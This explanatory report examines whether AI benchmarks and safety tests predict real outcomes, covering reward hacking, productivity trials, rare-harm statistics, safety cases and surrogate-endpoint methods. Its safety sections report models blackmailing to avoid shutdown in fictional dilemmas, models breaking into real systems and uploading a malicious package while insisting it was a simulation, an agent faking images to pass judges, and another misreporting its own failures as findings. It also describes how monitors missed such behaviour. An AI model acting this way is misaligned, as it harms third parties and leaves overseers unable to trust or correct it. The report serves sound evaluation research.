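Calling all of this reward hacking is debatable, because tests that combine features are harder even for an honest programmer to pass. If each feature works 95 percent of the time and failures are independent, a test that needs three features will pass only 0.95³, or about 86 percent, of the time. The gap therefore measures how far the visible tests overstate the program's quality, whether the cause is a trick or an ordinary mistake. Someone who has to rely on the program may find that more useful to know than the cause.

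Showing the agent harder tests does not reliably narrow the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but on several other tasks it hardly changed. On the compiler task it rose by 25 points, apparently because the agent struggled to satisfy so many conflicting demands at once.

Even a thorough set of tests can leave out something important. Claude Opus 4.6, under human supervision, wrote a C compiler that passed a standard collection of more than 900 test programs. On SpecBench, the compiler passed 97.8 percent of the visible tests and 83.3 percent of the held-out ones. It handled almost all valid programs correctly, but it also accepted many invalid ones that it should have reported as errors, such as a program that gives three numbers to a function that takes two. The standard collection mainly checks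 that valid programs run correctly, so the developers had no warning of this problem.

Passing a held-out test doesn't prove that code delivers the intended benefit. The same team came closer to measuring a benefit in earlier work, in which agents rewrote small routines used in training AI models. The agents could see a score based on how much faster each routine ran by itself. The researchers then put the routine into a full training program. In 73.8 percent of cases, the routine ran faster but the training didn't.

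### Do programmers get more done?

Whether AI helps programmers also depends on how long they spend giving instructions, checking the output and correcting it. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who chose 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed (95 percent confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), although the best models of the time could solve 40 to 52 percent of the problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

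That result is now old, and METR never thought it showed that AI slows programmers down in general. METR (2025) was more confident that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for developers who had been in the first trial, and 4 percent less for new recruits. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR believes the true benefit was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Lower pay probably also discouraged some people from taking part.

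Comparing work with and without AI is hard once people won't give it up. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing two models. METR randomly gave people either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and asked them to make a program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The experiment shows that the newer model was more useful for this task, but not how much either model helped compared with no AI.

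Time saved can also be a poor proxy for value. Suppose a programmer uses AI to build a chart in one hour that would once have taken ten. If the chart is worth only as much as two hours of her usual work, she would never have built it by hand, and AI has doubled the value of that hour even though it made the task ten times faster. For this reason, METR distinguishes speed on old tasks, speed on new tasks and the value of the work. In its survey of 349 technical workers, the typical respondent said AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but METR doubts the gain is that large.

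### Work that a client would accept

Researchers can also get closer to measuring the benefit by asking whether someone would pay for the result. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that professionals had completed, including product designs, animations and architectural plans. Half had taken a person more than 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good.

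The researchers first tried giving judges a checklist for each project. The checklists often failed, especially in design, because work could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. The researchers then asked for an overall judgement instead, and the judges agreed with each other more than 94 percent of the time.

In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent by July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and 17.9 percent for its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

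A better setup accounts for some of the rise. For the July results, agents had up to 24 hours per project and a computer with over 30 professional applications. A second AI agent also criticised each piece of work so that the first could revise it, a kind of feedback missing from METR's study. The improvement is still real, since customers can set up their agents in the same way.

Human judges are expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried replacing them with an AI judge adjusted to match human verdicts on older AI models. The AI judge ranked newer models in roughly the right order but badly overrated their work. It passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and supply realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5's 3D model was crude, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. A judge could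 discover this only by opening and inspecting the 3D model, which AI judges did unreliably.

Even a score of 100 percent on the Remote Labor Index wouldn't show that AI could replace freelancers. The benchmark leaves out projects that require talking to the client and work that is hard to judge in a web browser, such as the hidden parts of a website. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) makes a similar point about how self-contained the tasks are. The benchmark also uses judges in place of clients, and they can tell whether an advertisement looks professional but not whether it brings in customers.

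### Does the gap close as models improve?

The Remote Labor Index is the best evidence for the view that better models will close the gap between passing tests and doing useful work. Human judges accept sixteen times as many of the models' projects as a year earlier, which would not have happened if models were only getting better at satisfying narrow tests. The index score has also risen faster than scores on some conventional benchmarks. It more than doubled between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, while the score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, rose from 65.6 to 74.2 percent.

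The smaller gaps of stronger models on SpecBench support the same conclusion. They seem to conflict with the simulations by Pan and colleagues, in which larger agents often did worse on the true goal. Different proxies may explain this. In one simulation, stopping a car on the side road raised the average speed more than merging did, so a more capable agent was more likely to find that strategy. When software tests are good, writing a working program is often a reliable way to pass them, and a more capable agent is more likely to write one.

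The opposing view is that the gap moves to whatever the new tests leave out. The C compiler's developers, for example, had closed the gap on valid programs but left one on invalid programs. Claude Opus 4's failures likewise shifted from the tests to the quality of the code. Developers can test for quality too. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) describes a benchmark for which more than 20 maintainers wrote down what they would require before merging a change. The best model scored 13.4 percent on the benchmark's hardest part in June 2026. On a later version, Anthropic reports 49.1 percent for Fable 5.2 and 32.4 percent for Fable 5.1. If developers train models on such criteria, anything the maintainers forgot to write down could become the next gap.

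The research institute Epoch AI gave models some of its employees' everyday office tasks and marked the results against the standards it sets for staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models met 65 percent of the requirements, but that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs couldn't produce an answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that those newer models also fell short of the standard for employees.

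But a benchmark like Epoch's can make the gap look more permanent than it is. Epoch removed a chart-making task from the collection because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and that work is now partly automated. If testers keep dropping the tasks that AI has mastered, the remaining ones will always show a gap, however much useful work AI has taken over.

Both views can be true if people give better models harder work. The evidence suggests that the gap on a given task shrinks as models improve. But someone who trusts an agent with 5,000 lines of code this year may ask for 50,000 next year, and on SpecBench a tenfold increase in length added about 27 points to the gap in the worst runs. A stronger model would have to offset that increase before its user saw any improvement in reliability. The longer program is also harder for a person to check, so the user is more likely to rely on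 the tests.

METR's study can't settle whether the gap between test scores and maintainers' scores is closing. The maintainers' scores rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the difference could be due to chance, and it shrank when METR counted only the models that were the best of their time. The newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old. Repeating the review with today's models on the same problems would show whether that gap has closed, although the models may have memorised some of the solutions. To find out whether a gap now appears elsewhere, researchers would also need maintainers to review much larger changes and to record months later how much of the code they had kept.

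## Do passed safety tests show that a model is safe?

The benefit of a safe model is the harm it prevents. Nobody can observe that harm, whereas a customer knows whether a refund arrived and a maintainer can judge whether code is worth merging. Developers therefore mostly count failures in tests. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that measuring the success of alignment research is "enormously challenging", although benchmarks and automated audits can count common failures such as deception and flattery.

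### Training on the test

In 2025 Anthropic found that AI models from several companies sometimes acted very unethically in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI system learns that someone is about to shut it down and that this person is having an affair, and some models blackmailed the person.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training that would stop this. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 with three temptations: to blackmail someone, to sabotage research and to frame someone for a crime. On average it gave in 22 percent of the time. They then trained copies of the model on different material, measured in tokens (words or parts of words):

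| Training material | Tokens | Gave in to temptation |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with the AI also reasoning about its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person facing a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

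The last two models look equally safe on the test, but the one trained on giving advice had the best overall result in a broader automated audit that neither had trained for. Training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, had trained on dilemmas like the test and almost never resorted to blackmail in it. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas.

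Here the dilemmas are a surrogate, and each kind of training is a treatment. On a graph like the one Buyse and colleagues drew for cancer drugs, the last two models would share a horizontal position because their test scores improved equally, but one dot would be much higher than the other, so no single line could predict both. Training on the test's own kind of story can teach a model how to act in those stories and little else, much as the hypothetical drug stopped arrhythmias mainly in patients for whom they were harmless. After such training, the test can no longer reveal the wider problem.

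Training on material unlike the test was not enough. The researchers also had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the model gave in 19 percent of the time, hardly less than with no training. So the quality of the reasoning seems to have produced most of the improvement, and the improvement is better evidence of a general change because the training material differed from the test.

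In another experiment, documents about the constitution, combined with stories of AI systems behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the improvements from the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

A safety test would be better validated if its scores had risen and fallen with those of independently designed tests across many kinds of training, including kinds that didn't work. Developers would also have to keep anything resembling the test out of training. Kutasov and colleagues tried only a few methods, mostly on small and mid-sized models. Their audit is also another test by the same company, so it can't settle the question the way counting deaths did for heart drugs.

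Other work at Anthropic gives less reason to expect good behaviour to carry over. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training, but the models ended up with different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave. The same examples of good behaviour can evidently fit more than one set of values. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who were looking for the methods that generalised best.

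### The arithmetic of rare harms

Even a perfectly realistic test has trouble with rare failures. If a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, the probability that n independent tests show no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion uses would produce about 300,000 failures. The true number could be zero, but the tests can't show that. Lowering the bound to one failure in a billion uses would take about three billion tests without a failure.

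Suppose a model does something seriously harmful once in a million uses. There is a 99 percent chance that it will not do so in 10,000 tests, but it will do so about 1,000 times in a billion uses.

The bound also assumes that the tests are independent. If testers run 100 scenarios 100 times each, and the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, they have only 100 observations and the bound is about 3 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 scored a perfect 0 percent on Anthropic's tests of this kind of misconduct, but Kutasov and colleagues say this score does not guarantee safety. The tests covered three temptations. If these were a random sample of all the temptations a model might face, the bound would be 63 percent.

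That last figure is too pessimistic, because testers deliberately choose situations that are likely to cause trouble. If a test is 100 times as likely to provoke a failure as an ordinary use, 10,000 clean tests lower the bound to 3 in a million. But this calculation only works if that factor is known. Anthropic says one of its own tests probably produces a higher failure rate than a fixed environment would, because an AI auditor actively tries to elicit misbehaviour. It also says it doesn't know how often the same conditions arise in real use.

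### When a model can tell a test from real use

A test result applies to real use only if the model would act the same way in both. To reduce the chance that a model would recognise the blackmail scenario, Kutasov and colleagues used models whose initial training came before Anthropic published it. But a model may also infer from the situation itself that it is in a test. If this affects what it does, the tests don't measure how it will behave for users in situations that look real.

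Suppose a model passes 10,000 safety tests, but recognizes 9,500 of them as tests and mistakes the other 500 for real use. If it behaves differently when it recognizes a test, only those 500 results are evidence about real use. The upper bound on its failure rate is then about 6 in 1,000, or 6 million failures in a billion uses. Testers usually don't know how many tests the model mistook for real use, so they can't be sure of even this bound.

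A model can also mistake real use for a test. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four incidents in cybersecurity exercises built by an outside firm. Claude models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and they broke into real organisations' systems.

One of them, an internal research model, spent a long time checking whether the internet it had reached was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. When it later corrected this mistake, it stopped. That may have been luck, because when Anthropic reran the model from the same point, it stopped only about 5 or 6 percent of the time.

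In a harder case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model wrote repeatedly that everything was a simulation, and in July Anthropic largely accepted such statements as what the model believed. Its researchers later tested them by rerunning the model from points in the record with altered evidence. If a mistaken belief had caused the attack, weakening that belief should have stopped it. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue the task.

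Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. None of them had included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. The incidents were also rare. In July, Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three of the incidents, spread across six runs. At that rate of affected runs, a batch of 10,000 independent runs would have about a 65 percent chance of containing no incident.

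The audits also failed to distinguish clearly between two versions of Mythos 5. One had extra training in respecting boundaries, such as exercises that rewarded it for giving up on an impossible task. The other scored slightly worse on alignment, but within the usual variation between runs, and Anthropic's staff found it much more usable. Anthropic released the second version and now calls that choice a mistake. In a later experiment, which scored biased reasoning on a ten-point scale where lower is better, a version with more of the boundary training averaged 2.8 and the released model averaged 4.1.

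Anthropic has since built a simulated exercise that resembles the incidents. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run the model had said that the situation was in some way fake, and this time it was right. The lower rates are encouraging, but they don't show what the newer models would do if they thought they could hurt someone.

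### Safety cases

One reply is that nobody should rely on tests alone. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or release.

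OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. It treats full safety cases as a goal to build towards, because new abilities make AI harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* reports that the documents must cover alignment training, containment (keeping the model inside a closed environment) and live monitoring. It adds that someone from another team writes a dissenting report, and each senior reviewer can veto the training run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and again before release.

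Combining several kinds of evidence can support a much stronger claim than testing alone. Suppose tests show that a model attempts something harmful in at most 3 of 10,000 uses, and a monitor blocks 99 percent of attempts. Over a billion uses, the monitor lowers the maximum number that end in harm from 300,000 to 3,000. But this assumes that the monitor works equally well on kinds of attempts the tests didn't cover. If it blocks only half of those, as many as 150,000 uses could end in harm.

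Safeguards can share a weakness. Anthropic checked whether one of its monitors, which reviews a model's actions afterwards, would have noticed the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which described everything as a simulation, and about 50 percent when it saw only the actions and their results. But Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

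A safety case can't supply missing evidence. A safety case for the cybersecurity exercises would have been persuasive, but it would have rested on the false premise that the models were offline. It would, however, have stated that premise where a critic could check it, preferably one who didn't work for the developer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four outside organisations, including METR, would evaluate the company's models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. METR is also investigating Anthropic's incidents.

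### Incident reports

Incident reports come closer to outcome data than anything else in a safety case. A single incident can disprove a claim that something never happens, or reveal a situation nobody thought to test. According to Bu, OpenAI's guidelines require the company to publish the findings of its investigations into serious misalignment and notify affected third parties as soon as possible.

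But a lack of reports is reassuring only if someone would have noticed the harm. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident, which happened in January 2026 and was discovered in August. The company then searched about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious. Few harms leave such a clear trace. Before CAST, doctors had little reason to blame a drug when a heart patient died. Similarly, if an AI agent quietly damages a company's data, the company may blame an ordinary bug. Monitoring outcomes after release could catch some of these cases.

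An incident report can also misstate the cause, as Anthropic's July account did. A company that believed it only had to fix a configuration error would have had less reason to change how it trains its models.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research examines the calculations inside a model, so it could reveal misbehaviour that doesn't show in the model's words or actions. Lindsey, whose team does this work at Anthropic, argues that it is increasingly needed because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

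In principle, methods that read a model's internal state could show whether it takes its situation to be a test, and so which of its test results apply to real use. In the Mythos 5 investigation, they gave only weak evidence that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. These readings are also proxies, so researchers have to check that they predict what the model does. Finding no sign of a harmful intention could mean that there isn't one or that the method can't detect it. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these methods, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

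## How can evaluators check whether a test predicts outcomes?

Unlike safety testers, many companies can directly observe whether an AI product helps its users. They test the product offline on sample tasks and also run experiments with real customers. Schultzberg adapts the method that drug statisticians use for surrogate endpoints to show how a company can use both sets of results to check whether its offline test predicts how the product does with customers.

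### Treating each change as a trial

In the drug method, each past trial is one dot on a graph. For an AI product, each dot is a change to the system, such as rewritten instructions, a new way of searching the knowledge base or a different model. For each change to its support agent, the company compares results with and without the change on two measures: the share of sample replies graded correct, and the share of users' problems solved in a randomised experiment. If the changes that raised the grade most also solved the most extra problems, the grade can help predict how the next change will affect users.

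People can mean several things when they call an evaluation valid. Schultzberg distinguishes four levels:

| Level | Question for the support agent | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Does the grader judge a reply as a person would? | Agreement between AI and human graders |
| Cross-system | Does the evaluation rank different models as people would? | Benchmark scores compared with people's preferences |
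| User | Does a change help customers only by way of the grade? | The grade and the outcome for the same customers |
| Trial | Do changes that raise the grade also solve more problems? | Both effects, for many past changes |

A decision to release a change depends on the trial level, but developers typically check only the first two levels. At Nubank, for example, Gupta and colleagues tuned four AI graders, which then matched the majority verdict of three human analysts on 73 to 89 percent of test conversations.

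Even a grader that marked every reply correctly would not show whether the test predicts outcomes. Suppose two changes each raise the share of correct replies by 2 percentage points. One corrects details of a policy that customers rarely act on, and the other tells customers what to do when a refund goes to a closed bank account. Both would raise the test score equally, but only the second would do much to stop customers from writing in again.

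Schultzberg also proves that an evaluation can have user-level surrogacy without trial-level surrogacy, and vice versa. For example, changes might raise the score by either 1 or 2 points and either help or harm users by 1 point, with all four combinations equally common. Within each change, the whole effect on users can pass through the score, as Prentice required, if a higher score helps users in some changes and harms them in others. Longer replies might work like this, if some changes add useful steps and others add padding. But harm is equally likely whether the score rises by 1 point or 2, so the score is useless for deciding which changes to release.

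A measure can also fail Prentice's requirement and still predict outcomes. In the hypothetical case where all the arrhythmia drugs were equally toxic, their effect on arrhythmias failed the requirement but predicted their effect on deaths exactly. This helps AI evaluators, who can't check the requirement on a sample ticket because no customer is waiting for the reply.

### Removing the noise

A company never sees the true effects of its changes, only estimates from a limited number of tickets and customers. In Schultzberg's main example, a company has records of 200 past changes to its support agent:

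| | Effect on the evaluation | Effect on problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Average true effect (percentage points) | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Variance of the true effects | 4 | 0.09 |
| Variance of the random error | 1 | 0.09 |

The true effects are fairly closely related, with an R² of 0.6. But random error spreads the dots out, and the R² that the company would calculate from its records is

0.6 × 4/(4 + 1) × 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09) = 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24

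The company might wrongly conclude that its evaluation is nearly useless. It can correct the figure because it knows roughly how large the random errors are. Subtracting their variances (1 and 0.09) from the variances in its records (5 and 0.18) brings the estimate back to 0.6.

This correction assumes that the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. If the company grades the same conversations in which it measures outcomes, a batch with unusually many easy customers will raise both. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, errors with a correlation of 0.5 pushed the corrected R² up to 0.98. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, describes a way to detect the problem. Analysts take past experiments and randomly reassign which users count as having received the change. This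 removes any real effects, so any remaining relationship between two measures comes from shared error.

The correction can also fail if the company ran experiments only on changes that had done well offline, as Nubank did. In another of Schultzberg's examples, this screening raises the corrected R² to a perfect 1 when the true value is 0.6. Statisticians can repair the estimate only if they know the screening rule.

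### Release, test or drop

In the main example, about 43 percent of changes do nothing for customers or make things worse. A new change's evaluation result can tell the company whether to release it, drop it or run an experiment. If the change raises the evaluation score by x points, its predicted effect on problems solved, in percentage points, is

m = 0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5)

The slope of 0.093 is the covariance of the true effects (0.465) divided by the variance of the observed evaluation effects (5). The true effect varies around this prediction with a standard deviation of √(0.09 − 0.465²/5), or 0.216 points.

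Schultzberg assumes that the effects follow a normal distribution. A change that raises the score by 2 points then has a predicted effect of 0.19 points and a 19 percent chance of not helping. To bring that chance down to 5 percent, the predicted effect must be at least 1.645 standard deviations above zero, which is 0.356 points. The company can therefore release a change without an experiment if x is at least

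0.5 + (0.356 − 0.05)/0.093 = 3.8

Dropping a change is a mistake if it would have helped. With the same 5 percent limit, the company can drop a change if its predicted effect is −0.356 or lower, so x must be at most

0.5 + (−0.356 − 0.05)/0.093 = −3.9

Few changes are that good or that bad. The observed evaluation effects average 0.5 points with a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.2 points. About 7.1 percent of changes therefore score above the upper threshold and 2.5 percent below the lower one, and the other 90 percent still need an experiment. A looser limit or a better evaluation reduces that share:

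| True R² | Error limit | Release | Drop | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 99.4% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% |
| 0.6 | 5% | 7.1% | 2.5% | 90.4% |
| 0.6 | 10% | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 20.3% | 11.1% | 68.6% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

Even with an evaluation whose R² is 0.9, more than half the changes still need an experiment, because most changes have effects close to zero and their direction is hard to predict. Grading more tickets reduces the evaluation's random error. With an R² of 0.6 and a 10 percent limit, halving that error lowers the release threshold from 2.9 to 2.4 points.

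An experiment can also give an unclear answer. In this example, the random error in a typical experiment is as large as the typical effect. The experiment alone would leave an uncertainty of 0.212 points, only slightly less than the 0.216 left by the evaluation. Combining the two would reduce it to about 0.18, so the evaluation is still useful for changes that are also tested in an experiment.

The thresholds are exact only if the company knows the exact relationship between test results and outcomes. In simulations with a 5 percent limit, thresholds estimated from 100 past changes let through too many bad ones 20 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for thresholds estimated from 400. The assumption of a normal distribution matters more. When a fifth of the changes followed a different, weaker relationship without the company knowing, 26 percent of the released changes failed to help,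 although the limit was 10 percent.

### A grader that is less accurate on one version

An AI grader does little damage if it makes the same kinds of mistake on both versions. For example, a grader that passes 90 percent of correct replies and fails 95 percent of wrong ones shrinks every difference between versions by 15 percent and leaves R² unchanged.

The trouble starts when the grader is less accurate on one version. Suppose it passes 90 percent of the old version's correct replies but only 87 percent of the new version's, perhaps because the new ones have an unfamiliar style. With 10,000 replies from each version, the results would be:

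| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct replies | 6,300 | 6,500 |
| Correct replies that the grader passes | 5,670 | 5,655 |
| Wrong replies that the grader passes | 185 | 175 |
| All replies that the grader passes | 5,855 | 5,830 |

The new version is 2 points better but appears to be 0.25 points worse. Grading more replies would only make the company more confident of the wrong answer. An ordinary check against human graders could easily miss the problem, because the grader grades 92 percent of the old replies and 90 percent of the new ones correctly.

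Language models tend to favour text that they wrote themselves, so a model grader's accuracy could well change when a company switches its agent to another model. The company can correct for this by having people grade a sample of replies from each version and estimating the grader's accuracy separately for each. If the company knew only that the grader's accuracy differed by at most 3 points between versions, the true effect in this example could be anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2 points.

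### How well have evaluations predicted outcomes?

Schultzberg tried the method on public data from Upworthy, a website that ran randomised experiments to choose its headlines. The analysis used 183 pairs of headlines, each pair from a separate experiment. An AI grader rated from 0 to 100 how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. The outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

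Both measurements were fairly precise, but the corrected R² was only 0.023. With a 10 percent error limit, a new headline would have needed a rating 134 points higher than the old one, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. The rule therefore required an experiment for every change, as it should when an evaluation predicts almost nothing. This result is weak evidence about AI evaluations in general, because a clarity rating was unlikely to predict clicks in the first place. A headline that gives away the story may leave readers with less reason to click.

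*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, 2026) used the same archive to test language models as stand-ins for human participants. The models' raw answers recovered only 39 percent of the effect on real people. Adjusting the answers with human data closed the gap, so models with poor raw answers can still be useful to a company that has real outcomes to adjust them with.

Meta has much better evidence from a working product. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reads an AI assistant's replies and estimates how likely the user is to come back within six hours. The researchers run each new version of the assistant on the same 4,832 conversations, average the estimates and convert the difference between versions into a predicted effect on engagement over seven days. They then stopped changing the method and checked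 its predictions against 113 later comparisons between versions, from eight experiments.

They scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of predicted effects that were correct with the share of real effects that the method detected. The full method scored 81.1 percent, and the raw estimates without the conversion scored 34.3 percent. The raw estimates pointed in the wrong direction 31 times, while the full method never did.

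This shows that an offline test can predict the results of later experiments, at least for one product. But the 113 comparisons are not independent, because several can share the same group of users. The predictions were also less accurate when both versions used models of similar capability, as is the case for many everyday improvements. Meta uses the method to choose which versions to try first and still relies on experiments before release.

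### Why a rule in use needs random audits

When a company releases changes with large gains in its evaluation grade without running experiments on them, it stops measuring their effects. If its developers start finding ways, perhaps without realising it, to raise the grade without helping customers, the largest gains become the least trustworthy. But the company runs experiments only on changes with moderate gains, where the grade may still predict benefits to customers as it did before.

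Schultzberg simulated this problem with a 10 percent error limit. After the relationship broke down, 31 percent of the released changes failed to help customers. Close monitoring of the remaining experiments detected the problem in only 1.7 percent of the simulations.

The company can protect itself by running experiments on a random sample of the changes it is about to release. Auditing 40 percent of releases this way detected the problem in 96 percent of the simulations and cut the number of bad releases after the breakdown from 59 to 23. An audit doesn't have to delay a release, because the company can give the change to most customers and keep a small group on the old version. The sample has to be random because if staff audited only the changes they doubted, the results wouldn't show how the others performed.

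### Combining several early measures

Some outcomes take months or years to appear, even in an experiment. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining several early measures into one prediction of the later outcome. Researchers first use older data containing both the early measures and the outcome to estimate how well each measure predicts it. They then use the early measures from a new experiment to predict each participant's outcome, and compare the average predictions for the treated and control groups.

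Suppose each extra point on a maths test goes with a 0.4 percentage point higher chance of finishing school, and each extra point on a reading test with a 0.6 percentage point higher chance. If a teaching programme raises maths scores by 5 points but lowers reading scores by 1, the index predicts that the share of students who finish school will rise by 5 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.4 percentage points. The weights come from how each score relates to finishing school, so evaluators don't have to judge how much a gain in maths is worth compared with a loss in reading.

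The prediction is correct under three assumptions:

- Chance decides who gets the treatment, or researchers can adjust for everything relevant that differs between the groups.
- The treatment affects the outcome only through the early measures, which is Prentice's requirement applied to the whole set.
- People with the same early measures and background have the same prospects in the old data and the new experiment.

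Using several measures makes the second assumption more plausible. A misleading advertisement can attract many clicks without making anyone want the product, so an evaluator who counted only clicks would overrate the advertisement. An index that also includes time spent on the seller's website makes this error less likely.

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian job programme from the 1980s. In Riverside, a randomised trial had followed about 5,400 people on welfare for nine years and found that the programme raised their average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside the later Riverside results and built an index from data on 13,725 people in three other places. When they applied it to only the first 18 months of Riverside data, it predicted a rise of 6.1 points. The effect during those 18 months was 11.7 points, so an estimate that assumed it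 would last would have been nearly twice as high.

The success depended on how many months of data the index used. With three months, it predicted a rise of 1.1 points, and with nine months it predicted 4.2. Researchers studying a new programme wouldn't know how long to wait, so Athey and colleagues suggest building a public library of indices that have worked in past studies. The third assumption also failed a statistical test, although the estimated discrepancy was only about 1 point. Without that assumption, the 18 months of data are compatible with anything from a 7.6-point fall in employment to a 19.4-point rise.

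A shared cause can bias an index, just as it can a single surrogate. People with plenty of free time may use an app a lot both in their first week and six months later, so the index will overestimate the long-term effect of a change that increases first-week use. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), such hidden causes can even make a change look good when it drives users away in the long run.

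A company could use the index to estimate, from a week of data, whether a new version of its AI product will still be helping customers in six months. This would shorten the experiment, but the company would still have to run one, because the index requires early measures from people who have used the new version.

### Will the next change resemble the past ones?

All these methods assume that the next change will behave like the earlier ones. In the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe, participants generally agreed that a surrogate works well only within one class of experiment. For example, a relationship learned from changes to notifications could be very misleading about changes to how a site ranks content.

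Nubank's results suggest that the relationship between test results and outcomes can vary widely. In its debt agent, offline failures fell by 3.5 points and customer satisfaction rose by 40 points. In its card-delivery agent, failures fell several times as much, but satisfaction rose slightly less. The agents had different tests and customers, so a threshold that suited one could be badly wrong for the other.

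Mixing different kinds of change can also create a correlation that doesn't exist within any one kind. Suppose new models usually raise both the grade and the share of problems solved, while rewritten instructions usually lower both. The two kinds of change will form a rising line when plotted together, even if the grade predicts nothing within either kind. In Schultzberg's example, R² is 0 within each kind and 0.81 for the two combined. A company therefore has to decide which changes belong together before it looks at the results.

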